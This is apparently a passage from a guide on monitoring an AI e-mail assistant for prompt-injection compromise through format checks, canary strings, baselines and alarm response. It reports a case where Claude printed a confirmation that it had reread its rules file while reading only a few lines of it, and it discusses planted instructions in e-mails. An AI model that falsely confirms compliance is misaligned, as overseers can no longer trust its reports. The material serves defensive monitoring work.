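In tests with harmless questions, CanaryRAG's false alarm rate was between 0.08% and 0.15%. On the medical collection used for the attack tests, the false alarm rate was 0.13% and the detection rate was 99.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 760. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the probability that an alarm was correct would still be only 43%.

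Tokenization could affect CanaryRAG in another way. The method turns each canary string into tokens and searches the model's output for that exact sequence. As the German translations with different token counts showed, a model can write the same text with different tokens. If it did so with a canary string, the search would miss the string even though it appeared in the text. Comparing characters would avoid this problem, provided the software joins the output before searching it.

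The library could use an unexpected pattern alongside the CEDAR rule. It could add an invented visitor with a unique e-mail address to its records and raise an alarm if a reply contained that address. An intact assistant would have no reason to mention the address, even if it often got the first letters of its sentences wrong. The check would catch an attacker who made the assistant send out the whole list, but not one who obtained only a few real addresses.

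## Calibrating a format check and responding to an alarm

The CEDAR rule is a poor alarm because the intact assistant broke it in 36 of 200 test replies. The library's staff decide to replace it with an easier rule. They will test the program that checks the new rule, measure how often the intact assistant breaks it, and decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. They will have to measure that rate again after any change of model, tokenizer or decoding settings. Nobody has yet explained the reply with a T in third place.

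### Choosing a rule and testing the checker

Short fixed strings and rules about whole words are among the formats that models follow most reliably. The library's new rule requires every reply to end with a six-digit number. The software draws a new number for each e-mail, puts it in the assistant's system prompt, and removes it from the reply before sending. An attacker therefore cannot know the number in advance, although a planted instruction could still tell the assistant to end its reply with the number it was given.

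A rule can also be so easy that even a hijacked assistant follows it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that a safety test provides little information if it usually gives the same result for safe and unsafe models, and recommends a positive control, which means running the test on a model known to have the problem. The library's staff do this by planting their own instructions in 50 old e-mails and running them through a copy of the system that cannot send mail. In this invented trial, 40 of the 50 replies lack the number. Real attackers may write better instructions, so the 80% detection rate is probably optimistic.

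The wording of the rule matters too. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked nine models to answer 100 short questions in an exact number of words, varying only the wording of the length rule.

| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
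| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

A short, direct instruction with the number near the start did best, but negative wording is not always harmful. In a related test with eleven models, "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" did almost as well as the direct version. Wording can also change which model looks best. With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs swapped places. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that models may be unreliable across prompts that differ only in small details. The staff should therefore try a few wordings and measure the exact one they will use.

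Before measuring anything, the staff need to test the checking program on replies they have written by hand. Some should be correct but awkwardly formatted, with the number in bold, followed by a full stop, or written with a comma after the third digit. Others should be wrong in small ways, with two digits swapped or the number in the middle of the reply. The staff decide which replies should pass and correct the program where its results differ from their decisions.

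Replies in other languages need their own test cases. A Japanese reply might use full-width digits, which a plain comparison would reject. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) had to adapt its checking code to each language's quotation marks and commas, and dropped rules that only make sense in English. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) checks length rules by counting space-separated words in English but characters in Chinese.

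### How many trials a baseline needs

The staff run the new rule on 300 harmless old e-mails, once each, and the assistant prints the number every time. This does not prove that it never fails. If it fails with probability p on each e-mail, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the staff can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for the upper limit after n trials without a failure is 3/n. Kaur gives the exact numbers of trials:

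| Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one of the 300 replies had failed, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

At 40 e-mails a day, 3,000 trials would take 75 days and 30,000 would take about two years. Measuring a very low rate precisely takes even more trials than showing that it is below some limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would require ten million runs.

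Running 300 e-mails ten times each would not give the staff 3,000 independent runs, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same inputs. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in simple arithmetic problems. In one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7, so running the other versions thousands of times would have missed most of the failures.

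A common correction divides the number of runs by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per e-mail and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 3,000 runs are worth roughly 1,580 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are worth only 300. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final limit. For the library, it is simpler to run more e-mails once each.

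The test e-mails also have to resemble the ones the assistant will receive. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Finding no failures on such test prompts doesn't limit the failure rate in ordinary use. The staff should include long e-mails, forwarded threads, requests for tables, and every language their visitors use, and report the results for each group separately. If none of them fail, 300 English e-mails give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for English, but ten Spanish e-mails give a limit of about 26% for Spanish.

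The language of the instructions can affect a model's score even when the task stays the same. *IFMTBench* (2026) gave models the same translation tasks with instructions in seven languages. Scores varied by 26.9% across those languages for Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, and by 3.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A service for visitors from India could test its model on *IndicIFEval* (2026), which has about 800 human-checked examples in each of 14 Indian languages, before testing its own rule.

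### Setting the response in advance

How strongly to react depends on the probability of compromise and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Kaur uses a standard decision rule for releasing a model, which carries over to alarms: respond when

odds of compromise > cost of an unnecessary response / cost of a missed compromise.

Suppose that reading a reply before sending it takes 3 minutes, switching the assistant off for a day adds 8 hours of work, and dealing with a leak takes 20 hours. Reading a reply is worthwhile when the odds are above 1 to 400, and switching off the assistant is worthwhile when they are above 0.4 to 1. At the odds of 1 to 999 assumed earlier, the staff need not read replies that raise no alarm.

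Given the earlier failure rate of 6.3% for ordinary e-mails, a T in third place raises the odds to about 1 to 63. That justifies reading the reply but not switching off the assistant. The estimate is rough, because 11 failures in 175 e-mails are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 11%, but the decision is the same across that range.

With the new rule, the 300 clean trials and the 80% detection rate give a likelihood ratio of at least 80, so a missing number would raise the odds to at least 1 to 12. At those odds, the staff should again read the reply. If they completed 3,000 clean trials, the likelihood ratio would be at least 800 and the odds at least 0.8 to 1, high enough to justify switching off the assistant after a single alarm. Until then, a missing number should only delay the reply.

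All these figures become out of date when the system changes. A new model may follow the rule less reliably, a new tokenizer may split the number differently, and a higher sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Zhan and colleagues' results show that changes to the system prompt matter too. The staff record the settings with each baseline and start the count again after a change. If the library rents its model from a provider that updates it without notice, the staff should also repeat a small part of the test every week.

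### Why intact models drop easy rules

A baseline from single e-mails is a poor guide to long sessions, where the software may delete the rule from the model's input. When a session nears the model's input limit, many systems use compaction, in which the model writes a summary and continues from that alone. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction with agents that had to rebuild existing software without breaking three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the agents were explicitly instructed to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

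Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions on how to work. A format rule is an instruction on how to work. The library's number is fairly safe because it is in the system prompt, which the software in the study repeated alongside the summary. A rule that a user gives only in conversation can be lost if the summary omits it.

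Sometimes the model never receives the rule. Claude Code, a coding agent, reads standing instructions from files named CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's documentation describes as "context, not enforced configuration". According to the documentation, an instruction may have no effect because its file is in a folder the agent has not opened yet, is so long that the agent receives only the beginning, or contradicts another file. Users can run a command to see which files have loaded. For actions that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are commands that the software runs at fixed points whatever the model does.

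McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested how well Claude Code follows a configuration file. The file required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, which produced 16,050 functions, and a program checked each function for the comment. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance for each factor that varied.

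| What varied | Lowest | Highest | Detectable effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% | 67.7% | No |
| Position of the rule in the file | 61.8% | 67.7% | No |
| One, two or four instruction files | 61.7% | 68.2% | No |
| A contradicting rule in another file | 63.7% | 64.1% | No |
| Coding task | 45.1% | 84.4% | Yes |
| Software project | 56.7% | 67.7% | Yes |
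| Model (Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6) | 54.9% | 67.7% | Yes |

The evidence that length and contradiction make no difference is fairly strong within the tested range. For position and number of files, the study could have missed effects smaller than about six percentage points. The result for length conflicts with Anthropic's advice to keep each file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence. Neither the result nor the advice establishes what happens with files of several thousand lines.

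Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, ten more functions would lower compliance from 80% to about 69%. But the decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

The coding agent left its comment out of about a third of the functions in the reference condition, even though nobody was attacking it and copying the same short comment requires almost no knowledge of spelling. A fixed string is therefore a good choice only if the model reliably includes it in the task at hand. The library's assistant writes one number per reply, while the coding agent had to repeat its comment up to 25 times in a session and do other work in between.

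The newest model in the study, Opus 4.7, responded to 38 of its 150 prompts without writing any code, usually with a question about the task. McMillan reported these cases separately. A monitor that counted them as missing comments would have raised 38 false alarms.

### Nicknames and printed confirmations

Some programmers use a homemade format check to test whether a coding agent still has their instructions. In the instruction file, they tell it to call them by an odd name, such as "Mr Tinkleberry". When the name disappears from its messages, they assume the agent has lost the instructions and start a new session. Supporters compare the trick to the rock band Van Halen's contract, which banned brown M&Ms backstage so that the band could tell whether the organisers had read the rest of it. The name is easy to add, should appear in every message, and is unlikely to occur by chance.

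In McMillan's results, an agent without an instruction file did not write the "@tracked" comment in any of 1,669 functions, so an arbitrary marker that does appear almost certainly comes from the instructions. A missing marker is much weaker evidence that the instructions are gone. In sessions where the agent left out the comment at least once, it still wrote it in 55% of the functions after the first omission, which it could not have done if the rule had vanished from its context. A missing nickname may likewise be a temporary lapse, and some users report that agents follow such rules at the start and end of a session but not in the middle.

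The model may also keep using the nickname after losing other instructions, since a summary can keep one rule and drop another. Critics add that a well-designed tool would show users what is in the model's context. When a tool does not, a missing nickname is a reasonable cue to reload the instructions, because reloading takes little effort, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

A confirmation that an agent prints on request can mislead even more. *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a hook that regularly told Claude to reread a file of coding rules and then print "I reread CLAUDE2.md". Claude opened the right file and printed the sentence, but it had started using an option that limits how many lines the read command returns. On seven occasions it read 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, and skipped about four fifths of the file. The user noticed only after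 Claude had overlooked one of the rules.

The shortcuts apparently began after the hook had fired twice in quick succession, when a second full reading would have been pointless. Some commenters consider the agent's behaviour a sensible response to an unexplained order, while the author and others see it as misalignment. Either way, the printed sentence did not show that the agent had read the rules. The author now forbids partial readings, explains the purpose of the hook and has the agent grade its own compliance. A check outside the model would be more reliable. The log of the read command records the number of lines requested, so a program could compare that number with the length of the file.

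### One alarm from start to finish

The staff return to the reply with a T in the third position. The monitor has held it back, so they can investigate before anyone receives it.

The staff begin with the output before the mail program has formatted it and the full source of the visitor's e-mail, including any text too small or pale to see. The sentences begin with C, E, T, A and R. A model that had never received the rule would rarely get four of the five letters right, so a substitute model without the library's instructions is very unlikely. The assistant could still have been hijacked, because it could answer the visitor in nearly the right form and also carry out a planted instruction. The e-mail is a question about opening hours and contains no hidden text. If the staff had found a planted instruction, they would have treated the case as an attack and skipped the remaining tests.

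Next they rerun the e-mail in a new session with the usual system prompt and no earlier conversation, using the copy of the system that cannot send mail. They also try the visitor's question retyped in their own words, which would remove any instruction they had overlooked. Five of 20 replies to the original e-mail break the CEDAR rule, as do 6 of 20 replies to the retyped question. Most of the failures have "The" in third place. The question evidently makes the rule hard to follow. If an intact assistant fails on it 30% of the time, the T raises the odds of compromise only to about 1 to 300, instead of 1 to 63.

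The staff then replace CEDAR with the easier rule, and the assistant prints the six-digit number in all 20 replies to the original e-mail. In the trial with planted instructions, only 20% of replies had the number. An attack that leaves the number in place once would probably do so again, so the staff count the 20 replies as a single piece of evidence. This evidence divides the odds of an attack by five, to about 1 to 1,500, which is lower than before the alarm.

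These reruns would not reveal a temporary change to the system, so the staff compare its records with those from the baseline test. The model version, tokenizer, system prompt and decoding settings are the same. If the provider had switched models that week, the old failure rates would not have applied, and the staff would have had to repeat the baseline test before concluding anything from the T.

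Finally, they look for signs of compromise that do not depend on the format. The log shows that the assistant looked up the opening hours once and made no other tool calls. It did not open the visitor records or write to any other address. The reply does not contain the address of the invented visitor the library planted in its records.

The staff send the reply and record the alarm as a lapse. They add the e-mail to their test set and replace CEDAR with the six-digit number. If the log had shown the assistant searching the visitor records to answer a question about opening hours, they would have switched the assistant off at once, even if all five letters had been right.
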